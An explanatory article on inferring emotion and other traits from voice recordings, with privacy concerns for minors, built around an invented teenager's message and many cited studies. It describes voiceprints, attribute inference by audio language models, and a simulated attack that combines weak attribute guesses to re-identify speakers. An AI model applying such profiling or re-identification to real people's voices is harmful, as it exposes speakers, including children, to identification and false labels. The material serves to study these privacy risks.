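# Privacy and consent when emotion is inferred from voice recordings, especially of minors

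## How software infers emotion from a voice recording

Speech emotion recognition software assigns a speaker an emotion label or score based on the sound of the voice and sometimes the words. Companies build it into call-centre tools, content moderation and voice assistants, and health researchers use it to look for signs of mental illness. The recording can also indicate the speaker's identity, age and origin, and whether they are ill. This makes emotion inference a privacy problem, and a harder one when the speaker is a minor (under 18), because a parent usually has a say in whether to consent. The same software might also help a teenager at risk get help earlier.

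In an invented example, a 15-year-old sends a homework app a 30-second voice message that ends, "No, it's fine, I'll do it myself."

### From sound wave to measurements

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, which the phone measures thousands of times a second. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes ten years of collecting emotional speech from podcasts to train software that infers emotion. Every recording in the corpus has a single channel with 16,000 measurements a second. In that format, the teenager's 30-second message is a list of 480,000 whole numbers, a little under a megabyte.

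Thirty seconds is long for one emotion label, since a speaker can start out bored and finish furious. Busso and colleagues keep only clips of between 2.75 and 11 seconds, because listeners can't judge emotion well from shorter clips and the emotion may change during longer ones. They cut long stretches at pauses of at least 0.3 seconds. With the 11-second limit, the message becomes at least three clips, each with its own label. A product could skip this step and use one label for the whole message. Suppose the app does cut the message, and the last clip is six seconds long.

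For decades engineers chose by hand which measurements, called acoustic features, to take from such a clip. Pitch, or how high or low a voice sounds, corresponds to the fundamental frequency, which is the number of times per second the vocal folds open and close. Loudness depends mostly on the energy of the signal. Rodrigo and Duñabeitia (2025), in *Listening to the Mind*, define speaking rate as words per minute and count pauses between and within words.

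Jitter and shimmer measure how unsteady the voice is from one cycle to the next. *The Use of Voice Source Features for Sung Speech Recognition* (2021) defines jitter as the average absolute difference in length between consecutive cycles, and shimmer as the average absolute difference in their amplitude (the height of the wave). At 200 cycles a second, each cycle lasts about 5 milliseconds. If three consecutive cycles last 5.00, 5.04 and 4.98 milliseconds, the differences are 0.04 and 0.06, so the jitter is 0.05 milliseconds, or one per cent of a cycle. Nobody hears that as a wobble in pitch, but according to *Improving Speech Enhancement through Fine-Grained Speech Characteristics* (2022), jitter and shimmer both correlate with a breathy or harsh voice.

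Pitch and energy tend to be high in anger and low in sadness, according to *Classification of Emotions and Evaluation of Customer Satisfaction from Speech* (2021). They are also high when someone calls across a playing field, so engineers combine many features. *AVEC 2016* (2016), which describes a competition on recognising depression and emotion, uses a standard set of 88 features per clip, including the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of pitch and of loudness, the number of loudness peaks per second and the average length of the stretches in which the vocal folds vibrate. This reduces the teenager's six seconds from 96,000 numbers to 88, and a statistical classifier learns which combinations go with which label.

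### How a neural network learns its own features

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Its adjustable numbers, called weights, change during training until the output fits the examples. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, Li (2025) describes how speech work has gradually moved from hand-chosen features to ones that networks learn, but treats it as an open question whether learned features can fully replace hand-chosen ones.

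The widely used network wav2vec 2.0 first converts the waveform into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), each covering a short slice of sound. During training, the software hides some of the slices, and the network has to pick the true one from among decoys, using the sound on either side. This needs no human labelling, so the network can train on very large amounts of raw speech. HuBERT, a related network, predicts which cluster of similar sounds a hidden slice belongs to. WavLM does the same with noise and other voices mixed in. Whisper was instead trained on about 680,000 hours of audio paired with text. None of these training tasks involves emotion. The resulting vectors describe speech in general, so developers can use them for many other purposes.

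The numbers are also hard to interpret. One common version of wav2vec 2.0 produces 768 of them per slice at each of 13 layers, and none is labelled "pitch" or "pause". To infer an emotion from them, developers usually add a small classifier that pools the slices and computes one raw score per emotion. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the teenager's clip scores 2.0 for anger, 1.0 for neutral, 0.5 for sadness and −1.0 for happiness, the probabilities are 61, 22, 14 and 3 per cent. The app displays "angry" and may never show anyone the other probabilities.

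Training uses the same figures to adjust the model's weights. If the training label for a clip is "angry", the penalty is about 0.5, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to anger. If the label were "sad", the penalty would be about 2.0, and the weights would change more.

### Categories and scales

Someone chose the four emotions in that example. Many systems use named categories, often close to the psychologist Paul Ekman's six: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Others rate speech on continuous scales for valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal, also called activation (calm to excited). Researchers often add dominance (weak to strong). Busso and colleagues collect both kinds of label for every clip, using scales from 1 to 7.

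Scales can capture differences that a single label misses. Li gives the example of "hot" and "cold" anger, which are both unpleasant but sit at opposite ends of the arousal scale. A shout and a clipped "it's fine" would both be labelled "angry" in a database, though their arousal scores might be 6 and 2. Scales lose other distinctions, since fear and anger can both be rated as unpleasant and excited.

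### Where the labels come from

A network learns to recognise emotions from labelled examples, so someone has to decide the correct label for every training clip. The simplest method is to hire actors. In RAVDESS, a collection that Li describes, 24 professional actors perform set sentences in eight emotional states, and each clip's label is the emotion the actor was told to perform. However, Busso and colleagues point out that acted emotion is often exaggerated or stereotyped.

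Other researchers try to provoke real emotion with a task or staged situation meant to make people frustrated, amused or tense. They may then label the recording with the emotion the task was supposed to produce. People who know they are being observed may still behave unnaturally.

A third source is the judgement of listeners. Busso and colleagues have at least five people rate each clip. Each rater picks one main emotion from a list of eight or writes in another, and the emotion with the most votes becomes the label. If three of five raters call a clip angry, one calls it sad and one neutral, the label is "angry". If the votes split two, two and one, the label is "no agreement". Ratings on the scales are averaged. Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Audio System One Model*, instead train their network on the share of votes for each emotion, so for the first clip it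 learns to output 60 per cent angry, 20 per cent sad and 20 per cent neutral.

Researchers can also ask speakers to rate their own emotions, but such labels are rare. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) know of only two audio collections in which speakers rated themselves on scales. Speakers in MuSE did so straight after speaking, while those in IEMOCAP first watched the recording of themselves, which put them partly in the position of an outside observer.

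A recording can have emotion labels from more than one source, and a developer has to choose which to treat as correct. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) uses Emozionalmente, an Italian collection of 6,902 clips, because each clip is labeled with both the emotion the speaker was asked to express and the judgments of five listeners.

The emotion labels in large collections of voice recordings mostly come from listeners. So when the homework app displays "angry, 61 per cent", it means at most that people like those who rated the training clips would probably call this clip angry, not that the teenager feels angry.

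### Classifiers and audio language models

The software described so far is a purpose-built classifier with a fixed set of outputs, so a developer who wants to add "bored" to the four emotions has to train a new version. An audio language model is a language model that takes sound directly as input and can answer questions about a recording. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three parts: an encoder that turns the sound into vectors, a projector that converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself, which writes the reply.

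The app's staff could ask an audio language model "Which emotion is this?" about the teenager's clip, or "How excited does the speaker sound, from 1 to 7?", or "Is the speaker female?" Bellver-Soler and colleagues mention that people can also ask such a model who is speaking and what else is in the recording. The model will usually produce an answer, right or wrong. The researchers' own system combines elements of the two designs. It converts each possible answer, written as text, into a vector and scores how closely that vector matches the sound. A new question therefore needs no new training, but the system covers only what its training data covers, which is mainly emotion.

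The difference matters for privacy because a classifier with four emotions cannot output an age or a diagnosis. With an audio language model, the user chooses the purpose by typing a prompt, and can do so years after a teenager sent the recording.

Older voice products were more limited in what they could infer about emotion, partly by accident. They ran three programs in sequence. The first turned speech into text, the second, a language model, wrote a reply, and the third read the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Continuous Voice Interaction with GPT Live* describes how this arrangement ignored cues such as tone and pacing, and how later models that process the audio directly keep details that a transcript loses. In the older arrangement, the language model would have received the words "No, it's fine, I'll do it myself" but no information about how the teenager said them. This gave only some protection,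 because words carry emotion too. El-Tawil and colleagues describe valence as tied more closely to the words and arousal as conveyed mainly by the sound. The company also had the audio before it had the transcript, and could have kept it.

### Accuracy, chance level and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of clips that the software labels correctly. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put the chance level at 25 per cent for four emotions, 14.3 per cent for seven and 12.5 per cent for eight. An accuracy of 50 per cent is therefore twice the chance level with four emotions and four times the chance level with eight.

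Those figures are for a test that contains each emotion equally often. Everyday speech is mostly neutral, so accuracy on it can be very misleading. The invented counts below are for 100 clips, 80 of them neutral.

| Correct label | Software output: neutral | Software output: angry | Software output: sad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 74 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Angry | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Sad | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

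The software gets 74 + 6 + 2 = 82 clips right, an accuracy of 82 per cent. A program that printed "neutral" every time would score 80 per cent. The accuracy figure also does not show that the software misses eight of the ten sad clips, which are probably the ones a school counsellor would care about most.

Macro-F1 reveals this by scoring each emotion separately, using recall and precision. Recall is the share of the truly sad clips that the software found, here 2 of 10, or 0.2. Precision is the share of its "sad" labels that were correct, here 2 of 4, or 0.5. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.29 for sadness. The same formula gives 0.60 for anger and 0.89 for neutral. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.59, so the ten sad clips count as much as the eighty neutral ones. The program that always prints "neutral" scores 0.30.

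When software predicts emotion as a rating on a scale, researchers often measure its accuracy with the concordance correlation coefficient. The coefficient equals 1 when predicted and true ratings match exactly and is around 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also drops when the predictions rise and fall with the true ratings but are consistently too high.

### Four kinds of data from one message

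By now the homework app may hold several kinds of data about the 15-year-old. The recording contains the most information, including the words, the tone, whatever the voice reveals about the teenager's identity, and perhaps a brother arguing in the background. Anyone who keeps it can analyze it later with new software.

The features are measurements taken from the recording. A table of 88 averages and percentiles does not let anyone play back the sentence. However, learned features, such as the vectors from wav2vec 2.0, can hold enough detail to recover the words, and networks of this kind are also used for speech recognition. A statement that only features are stored is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind.

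A voiceprint is a numerical template made from a person's voice to recognise them again. Developers typically train a network until it produces similar vectors for recordings of the same speaker and dissimilar vectors for recordings of different speakers. The software then compares a new recording with the stored template and reports a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Emotion recognition does not require a voiceprint, but a company that makes one can connect the teenager's message to other recordings of the same voice, including ones made under another name.

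The inferred emotion is the smallest item, perhaps one word and a percentage. The teenager never stated it and may not know it exists. It can also be wrong in a way the recording cannot. If the app deletes the audio that night, "angry, 61 per cent" can stay in the teenager's profile with no recording left to check it against.

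## Whether the inferred emotion is the one the speaker feels

The 15-year-old who told the homework app "No, it's fine, I'll do it myself" may have felt embarrassed and tried to sound calm, but come across as angry. If so, the app's result of "angry, 61 per cent" matches how the message sounded but not what the teenager felt.

### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

Felt emotion is the emotional state the speaker is in. Expressed emotion is what the speaker puts into the voice, sincerely or as a performance, so a receptionist with a headache can still sound cheerful. Perceived emotion is what a listener thinks the speaker feels. The three often match, but they differ when speakers hide or fake a feeling, or when a listener misreads them.

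Each way of labelling a training clip measures something different.

| Source of the label | What the label measures | How it can miss the speaker's feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to an actor | The emotion the actor tried to express | The actor may feel nothing of the kind |
| A task meant to provoke an emotion | The feeling the researchers expected | The same task may amuse one person and annoy another |
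| Listeners' votes | Perceived emotion | Listeners can agree and still be wrong |
| The speaker's own report | Felt emotion, as far as the speaker knows it and will admit it | People forget, and a teenager may not want to tell an adult |

Only labels based on the speaker's own report directly describe the emotion felt, and such labels are rare. Most published accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with listeners' judgments or with the instructions given to an actor.

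Listeners don't always agree with one another either. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) reports their disagreement on the podcast corpus of Busso and colleagues as normalised entropy, which is 0 when every listener picks the same emotion and 1 when the votes spread evenly over all nine categories. If five listeners cast one vote each, a clip scores above 0.6 only when they name at least four different emotions. About 26 per cent of the clips in one test set and about 34 per cent in the other score above 0.6. It is hard to say what a correct label for these clips would be.

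### From a vocal cue to a feeling

The argument that software can tell what a speaker feels rests on four premises:

1. Anger changes people's voices in a fairly regular way.
2. Other causes seldom produce the same change.
3. The software measures the change and has learned to call it anger.
4. What holds for the speakers in the training data also holds for this speaker.

If all four are true, a teenager whose clip gets the label "angry" is probably angry.

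Anger often alters a voice, and pitch and energy tend to rise with it, though some people go quiet when they are furious. Hurry, a noisy bus or a bad phone line can also raise these measurements, so even if most angry people speak loudly, it doesn't follow that most people who speak loudly are angry. The emotion labels that the software learns usually come from listeners. If listeners tend to mistake the clipped speech of an embarrassed person for anger, software that copies them perfectly will make the same mistake.

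The main scientific objection is to the last premise. Vocal cues vary by person, culture and situation, so the same sound may not mean the same thing from different speakers. One family's normal volume at dinner would suggest a quarrel in another. On this view, a six-second clip leaves out what a listener most needs to know, such as how this teenager usually talks and what had just happened.

Defenders of the technology can reply that imperfect cues can still carry information. Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested their network on 21 speech collections it had not trained on, covering 13 languages. It reached an average macro-F1 of 0.433, compared with 0.172 for guessing. It still reached 0.419 on the 17 collections where the words gave no hint of the emotion, so the sound alone must carry some cues that hold across languages.

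Both sides can be right, and the same experiment also provides evidence for the objection. Another network, emotion2vec+, scored 0.667 on the 21 collections, but it had been trained on 17 of them. On the other four, the two networks had similar scores. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from training on particular speakers, languages or recording conditions. In most of these collections, the correct answer was the emotion an actor had tried to portray. The result is good evidence that software can often recognise an expression, but it doesn't test whether anyone felt the emotion.

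### Speakers the software has never heard

If people differ in how they sound when angry, software should recognize emotion more accurately in voices it was trained on than in new ones. In October 2026 Baah-Mensah and Owusu measured this difference by training each of seven model configurations from five published papers under two conditions.

In the control condition they followed common practice and split the clips at random, so the same speakers appeared in both training and testing. In the strict condition no test speaker appeared in training. For RAVDESS, which has 24 actors, they held out four at a time over six rounds, so that every actor served as a test speaker. They held out one speaker at a time for EMO-DB and SAVEE, two other acted collections, which have only ten and four speakers. For EARS, a larger collection, they split the 107 speakers into five groups and tested one model.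 They also calculated the averages used to rescale the measurements from the training speakers alone, because an average that includes the test speakers can leak information about their voices.

| Collection | Chance level | Accuracy, same speakers | Accuracy, new speakers | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | 12.5% | 52–92% | 37–71% | 14–48 |
| EMO-DB | 14.3% | 62–97% | 53–90% | 7–39 |
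| SAVEE | 14.3% | 55–89% | 25–59% | 22–63 |
| EARS (one model) | 14.3% | 80% | 50% | 31 |

Knowing the speaker helps because a network can learn what anger sounds like from one particular actor and then detect that sound. An actor's identity alone doesn't reveal the emotion, since every actor in these collections performs every emotion.

Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that most of the published performance on acted speech comes from recognising speakers. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the speakers weren't the only difference between the control and strict tests in four of the seven configurations. For those four, the original papers had added copies of the clips with the pitch shifted or the tempo stretched before splitting the data. The control test could therefore contain near-duplicates of training clips, while the strict test used only clean recordings. The other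 three configurations had no such copies and lost between 7 and 31 points. That is probably a fairer estimate of how much performance drops when the speakers change, and the drop is still large. SAVEE is an extreme case, since holding out one of its four speakers leaves at most three to learn from.

The configuration built on wav2vec 2.0 did best with new speakers. Its accuracy fell by 7 points on EMO-DB, to 90 per cent, and by 14 on RAVDESS. Its network had already been trained on 960 hours of ordinary speech, which may have made it less dependent on individual voices. Baah-Mensah and Owusu tested only one model of this kind, so they leave the explanation open.

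A new user of the homework app is a new speaker, so the figures for new speakers are the relevant ones, whatever the company advertises. The app might become more accurate if the company trained it on the teenager's own past messages, but that would give the company a reason to keep those messages.

### Speech that nobody acted

Acted speech makes the task easier. In *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025) trained networks on podcasts and scored them by recall averaged across emotions. With four emotions, guessing scores 0.25. Their best network at that stage scored 0.61 on new podcast clips and 0.81 on acted sentences from EMO-DB, which it had not trained on. When they mixed city noise into the podcast clips at the same level as the speech, its score on them fell to 0.55.

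They also found that accuracy was unequal between speakers, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A coefficient of 0 means that accuracy is the same for every speaker, and 1 means that the software is accurate for only one speaker. On podcasts, the coefficient averaged 0.33 across the networks that beat chance. The software can therefore hardly work for some people even when its overall score is good.

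The highest published score for recognizing eight emotions in natural speech appears to be a macro-F1 of 0.44. Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (2025) report it in *ABHINAYA*, which describes their entry in a competition on podcast clips. The test set had equal numbers of each emotion, so guessing would score about 0.125. Their system takes a majority vote among five models, some using the audio and some a transcript. It came fourth of 166 entries with 0.42, then reached 0.44 after they finished training one of the models. The official winner, *MEDUSA* (2025), scored 0.43. In October 2026, Bellver-Soler and colleagues compared more than a dozen systems on other clips from the same podcast collection, and none scored above about 0.40.

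Scores for individual emotions vary widely around the average. On their validation clips (clips set aside for choosing between models), Dutta and colleagues report an F1 of 0.63 for happiness, 0.56 for sadness and 0.51 for anger, but only 0.26 for fear and 0.23 for contempt. Each emotion had the same number of validation clips. Anger is rare in everyday speech, so a larger share of the "angry" labels would be wrong there.

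Someone who deletes a recording but keeps the transcript still has much of the evidence about the speaker's emotion. A language model given only the transcripts scored 0.33 on the validation clips, while the best single model working from audio scored 0.38. For fear, the transcripts were the better guide.

### Children and teenagers

Most research on speech emotion recognition concerns adults, according to *Speech emotion recognition in adults and children*, a review by Gudivaka, Polipogu and colleagues. The broadest recent test on younger speakers is *ChildVox*, in which Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran neural networks on 17 collections of sounds, most of them from children. The table gives results for three of the collections labelled by emotion or need.

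| Collection | Speakers | Labels | Best macro-F1 | Guessing, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-BESD | 70 children aged 6 to 12 | Anger, happiness, sadness, neutral | 0.892 | 0.25 |
| What's in a cry? | 24 infants | Hunger, loneliness, discomfort | 0.326 | 0.33 |
| ReCANVo | 8 minimally speaking people aged 6 to 23 | Six states, such as delighted or frustrated | 0.446 | 0.17 |

The 0.892 is about twice the best podcast score, but it should be read with care. Feng and colleagues used different children for training and testing, so the flaw that Baah-Mensah and Owusu exposed doesn't apply. They don't say whether the children were acting. However, each child contributed exactly five utterances for each of six emotions in both Telugu and English, 4,200 in all. Spontaneous speech is unlikely to produce such even counts, so somebody almost certainly prompted the children. The test also left out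 fear and disgust, which may have made it easier. The choice of network made a large difference too, with WavLM scoring 0.892 and Whisper 0.532 on the same recordings.

On infant cries, the best network did no better than chance. The ReCANVo score is well above chance but may be inflated, because Feng and colleagues split the recordings by utterance rather than by speaker. With about 7,000 recordings from only eight people, the same voices were bound to appear in both the training and test sets.

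Emotion recognition is less accurate on children's unprompted speech. The FAU-AIBO corpus contains recordings of German schoolchildren talking to a robot, and models are usually trained on one school and tested on another. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues got an average recall of 0.717 for telling negative from other speech, where guessing gives 0.5, and 0.454 for five classes, where guessing gives 0.2. The best combined entries in a 2009 competition on the same recordings had reached 0.712 and 0.440, so recall had improved by only about one percentage point after fifteen years of larger networks. The newer figures also overstate performance, because the researchers deliberately picked the settings that did best on the test set.

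General-purpose audio language models do worse still on these children without training for the task. *Why Tell an Audio Language Model What It Can Already Hear?* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller, 2026) reports average recalls between 0.21 and 0.25 for three openly available models, where chance is 0.20. One of the three, Audio Flamingo 3, had scored 0.75 on acted English from adults, with four emotions to choose from. Feng and colleagues prompted a newer commercial model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, without extra training, and it did no better, scoring 0.22 on a balanced subset of ReCANVo. An older open model that they had trained on such data scored 0.51.

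None of these scores is for teenagers as a group. ReCANVo's age range covers the teenage years, but its eight speakers all have developmental conditions and speak little. The nearest comparison is a study of faces, *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, in which Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) tested five programs that had learned facial expressions almost entirely from adults. The programs correctly labelled 48 to 69 per cent of pictures of 10-to-17-year-olds, against 66 to 96 per cent of posed studio portraits of children. Results for faces are at best a hint about voices. A boy's pitch drops a long way when his voice breaks, so results from adults or younger children can't safely be applied to a 15-year-old. A company that quotes an accuracy for teenagers should be able to show that it tested the system on teenagers.

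### A pupil wrongly recorded as hostile

Even with scores like these, emotion inference can threaten privacy, because people read the labels and believe them. If nobody did, one could fairly argue that there was no threat, since privacy is about what others can learn about a person, and they can learn nothing from a label that is mostly noise.

Suppose that the 15-year-old's school uses the homework app, and that the app's staff page displays "hostile" wherever the classifier's output was "angry". The new word goes beyond the training data, because anger can pass in a minute, while hostility is an attitude towards somebody. The pupil was actually embarrassed and had a sore throat. A teacher reads the profile before a meeting, takes the pupil's short answers for sullenness and presses harder. The pupil's voice rises, and the app records a second entry. The school now treats the pupil differently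 because of a false inference.

Getting such an entry corrected is difficult. The app may have deleted the audio, and even with the audio a second listener might not settle the matter. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) reports that human raters who listened to recordings of 65 patients and relatives reached an agreement score of 0.76 for happiness but only 0.23 for anger, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The anger figure probably rests on very few clips. The pupil's best defence against a false label would be to explain what the evening was really like, which means telling the school about a private embarrassment.

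More accurate software would help this pupil, but it wouldn't help everyone. In an invented example, a school has 1,000 pupils, and 20 of them are angry when they record a message on a given day. The weaker program flags 60 per cent of the angry pupils and 5 per cent of the rest. The better one flags 95 per cent of the angry pupils and 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Weaker program | Better program |
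|---|---|---|
| Angry pupils flagged, out of 20 | 12 | 19 |
| Other pupils flagged, out of 980 | 49 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 20% | 66% |

The better program spares 39 pupils a false record. It also shows staff that seven more pupils are angry, including any who wanted to keep it to themselves, so even a correct label can do harm. The ten pupils it still wrongly flags may be worse off than before. A teacher who knows that four in five flags are false has good reason to ignore them all, but once two in three are correct, a pupil who says "I wasn't angry" is harder to believe. The share of flags that are false rises as the condition gets rarer, which matters a great deal for something like suicide risk.

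A school could not fill in this table from published scores, because the table counts 20 pupils who actually feel angry, while published tests almost always compare the software's output with listeners' votes or with the emotion actors were told to express.

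## What else a voice recording reveals about the speaker

Besides an emotion label, the recording of the 15-year-old's message can reveal who is speaking, what the speaker is like, and who else is in the room. Luo and colleagues list these as separate privacy risks: leaks of identity, inference of sensitive attributes, and leaks about bystanders and surroundings. A measure against one may do nothing about the others. For example, if the homework app deletes the pupil's name from the file, a listener can still hear the brother arguing in the background.

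A recording made to measure emotion also contains information about the speaker's age, sex, identity and accent. Pitch tends to rise with anger, but it also depends on the length and thickness of the vocal folds, which differ between men and women and between children and adults. The shape of the throat and mouth strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, which helps people recognise a friend on the phone. Accent affects how a person pronounces vowels and consonants. The microphone records all of this, along with any nearby noise, as a single wave, so an app cannot record the effects of anger separately.

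Converting a recording into vectors doesn't reliably remove information about the speaker. In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, Chhaglani (2026) tested four networks that developers use to detect sounds such as alarms, breaking glass and coughs. Using only the networks' vectors, a simple classifier trained on one two-second clip per speaker picked the right speaker out of five 43 to 72 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Another classifier distinguished men from women with 73 to 100 per cent accuracy, though its training data may have included the same people. Five speakers are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but the vectors clearly contained information that isn't needed to detect an alarm.

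### Who is speaking

Tests on children's speech had shown by 2012 that a short recording can often identify the speaker. Safavi, Najafian and colleagues (2012), in *Speaker Recognition for Children's Speech*, built a statistical model of each child's voice and then tried to recognise the child from ten seconds of other speech. In simulated classes of 30, the software identified the right child about 90 per cent of the time at ages 5 to 8 and 99 per cent at ages 12 to 16. In simulated schools of 288, where a random guess would be right once in 288 tries, it was right 81 per cent of the time with children of all ages and 93 per cent when all were aged 12 to 16.

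The children wore head-mounted microphones, so a noisier recording, such as a message sent from a bus, would be harder to match to a speaker. The researchers also had helpful uses in mind, such as a tutoring program that recognises a pupil without a login, or a check on who a child is really talking to online.

However, a young child's voiceprint goes out of date. In *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification*, Shetty, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. With recordings from the same school year, their baseline system's error rate fell from about 13 per cent in kindergarten to about 4 per cent in tenth grade. *ChildAugment* (2024) reports the same trend for software trained on adult voices, probably because older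 children sound more like adults.

Shetty and colleagues then used recordings of eight children made once a year from first to fourth grade. The baseline error averaged 18 per cent within a year, 31 per cent when the recordings were a year apart, and 36 per cent when they were two or three years apart. Their methods cut the error to 25 per cent for recordings a year apart, but only to 33 per cent for those three years apart.

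Young children therefore get some protection as their voices change with age, at least from being matched by voice alone. This protection is weak against a company that hears from a child every week, because the company can keep updating the voiceprint. A voiceprint made at 15 may also last longer than one made at 7, since adult voices are fairly stable, but none of the eight children was a teenager.

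### What the speaker is like

Attribute inference means estimating a fact that the speaker didn't state. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether audio language models can infer eight such facts from the sound of a voice: age, gender, accent, education, income, social stratum, weight and health. They collected 22,064 clips, mostly from videos of public lectures, and took the labels from speakers' official biographies and public records. They excluded any fact that a biography only implied.

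The results, from January 2026, cover 13 models. The researchers told each model to act as a forensic voice profiler and ignore the words. A language model then graded the answers, counting every refusal as wrong. The table leaves out age and accent, for which the chance level is less clear.

| Attribute | Guessing | Average of nine open models | Best of all 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 92.89% | 96.44% |
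| Income | 33% | 25.87% | 61.19% |
| Education | 25% | 14.52% | 58.25% |
| Social stratum | 33% | 26.63% | 47.16% |
| Weight | 25% | 25.02% | 43.77% |
| Health | 50% | 42.94% | 49.60% |

Gender is the only trait these models can generally identify from a voice. The nine models that the researchers class as open source refused just 0.62 per cent of the questions about it. Few speakers keep their gender secret, though a transgender pupil might.

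The 61.19 per cent score on income was Qwen3-Omni-Flash's, against a chance level of 33 per cent. The runner-up, MERaLION, scored 51.74 per cent, but when Wang, Lin and colleagues gave the models empty audio, MERaLION's answers followed almost the same pattern as they did with real voices. If a model that barely uses the recording can be right about half the time, either one income band was more common than the others or the marking was generous. Qwen3-Omni-Flash's lead over a stock answer may therefore be closer to 10 points than to the 28 suggested by the chance level.

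Refusals lower some of the averages, particularly for income, where the open models refused a fifth of the questions. They can't explain the education average, which is far below chance even though only 5 per cent of the questions were refused. The health clips contain coughs, sighs and laughter, so that result is weak evidence about detecting illness in ordinary speech. The weight clips come from a separate collection of recordings of 345 people whose weight was on record.

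Wang, Lin and colleagues also ran the test on transcripts. For most attributes, the best model with audio beat random guessing, while the best model with transcripts scored well below it. They conclude that the voice reveals these attributes and the words don't. That is plausible for gender, but a score below chance is odd evidence for it, because the models may have often declined to answer or kept giving the same wrong answer. So the comparison doesn't show that a transcript is safe to keep.

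OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about a speaker's weight and 94 per cent of those about income. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash refused 61 per cent of income questions but under 2 per cent of gender questions. Adding an instruction to respect privacy raised six models' average refusal rate on income questions from 28 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, but their average rate on gender questions stayed below 1 per cent.

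Newer models refuse less often than one might hope. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,345 of the HearSay clips to ask eight model variants about five of the attributes. It counted refusal as the correct response. The table shows accuracy on the questions that a model answered, with the refusal rate in brackets.

| Attribute | Guessing | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-Omni | GPT-4o-Audio |
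|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 25% | 42% (4%) | 25% (4%) | 45% (1%) | 20% (21%) |
| Health | 50% | 43% (7%) | 42% (1%) | 49% (0%) | 45% (11%) |
| Income | 33% | 46% (3%) | 52% (0%) | 45% (0%) | 50% (98%) |
| Social stratum | 33% | 27% (4%) | 18% (5%) | 1% (1%) | 37% (17%) |
| Weight | 25% | 42% (3%) | 35% (4%) | 42% (0%) | 21% (92%) |
| All five | about a third | 40% (4%) | 35% (3%) | 36% (0%) | 34% (45%) |

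GPT-4o-Audio, the oldest of the four models, was the only one that often refused to answer, and its 50 per cent accuracy on income is based on about ten answers. The other three nearly always answered, and were right 35 to 40 per cent of the time across all five attributes, where guessing would give about a third. These models now have successors, but on this evidence there is good reason to doubt a company that claims it can infer a speaker's social class or health from their voice.

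Lectures are also an easy setting in some ways, because speakers have usually rehearsed and tend to speak clearly into a decent microphone. A model might link a high income with a polished delivery or even the acoustics of the hall, and both cues are missing when a pupil mumbles into a phone.

### How several weak guesses single out one person

Poor accuracy on each attribute is less reassuring because attributes can be combined. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026) describes 72 celebrities by gender, one of three age groups, one of 29 accents (using nationality as a stand-in) and one of six types of profession, which allows 1,044 different profiles. When the true attributes were used, 39 per cent of the celebrities had a profile that no one else in the group shared, and 65 per cent belonged to a set of fewer than five people with the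 same profile.

The researchers then replaced the true attributes with guesses from classifiers trained on other celebrities' voices. From a single utterance, the classifiers were right 99 per cent of the time on gender, 76 per cent on age group, 64 per cent on accent and 53 per cent on profession. Despite these mistakes, on average the share of celebrities with a unique profile stayed the same and the share in sets of fewer than five went up, because a mistake can move someone into a rare combination as well as out of one.

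To see whether this identifies anyone, Rahman and colleagues simulated an attack. The attacker has one recording of an unknown speaker and many named recordings of each of the 72 celebrities. The attacker runs the same classifiers on every recording, looks for celebrities whose profile exactly matches the unknown speaker's, and picks one at random if there are several. The attack identified the right speaker 33 per cent of the time, compared with the 1.4 per cent expected if every profile had been identical.

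Oddly, the attack did worse, failing 72 per cent of the time, when the attacker compared the guesses with the celebrities' true attributes. This is probably because classifiers repeat their mistakes. If the software labels a Dutch speaker as German in one recording, it will probably do so in the next, so the two profiles will match and can still identify the speaker even though both are wrong.

In a larger group, fewer people would have a unique profile, and a school has fewer accents than a list of international celebrities. Four attributes can still help narrow down who is speaking. Suppose somebody at an invented school of 1,000 pupils leaks the 15-year-old's message without a name, and a classmate's parent runs it through an audio language model.

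| Guess about the speaker | Share of pupils it fits | Pupils left | Chance that the guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy | 50% | 500 | 95% |
| Aged 14 to 16 | 40% | 200 | 70% |
| Has a Polish accent | 5% | 10 | 65% |
| Lives with a small child | 30% | 3 | 80% |

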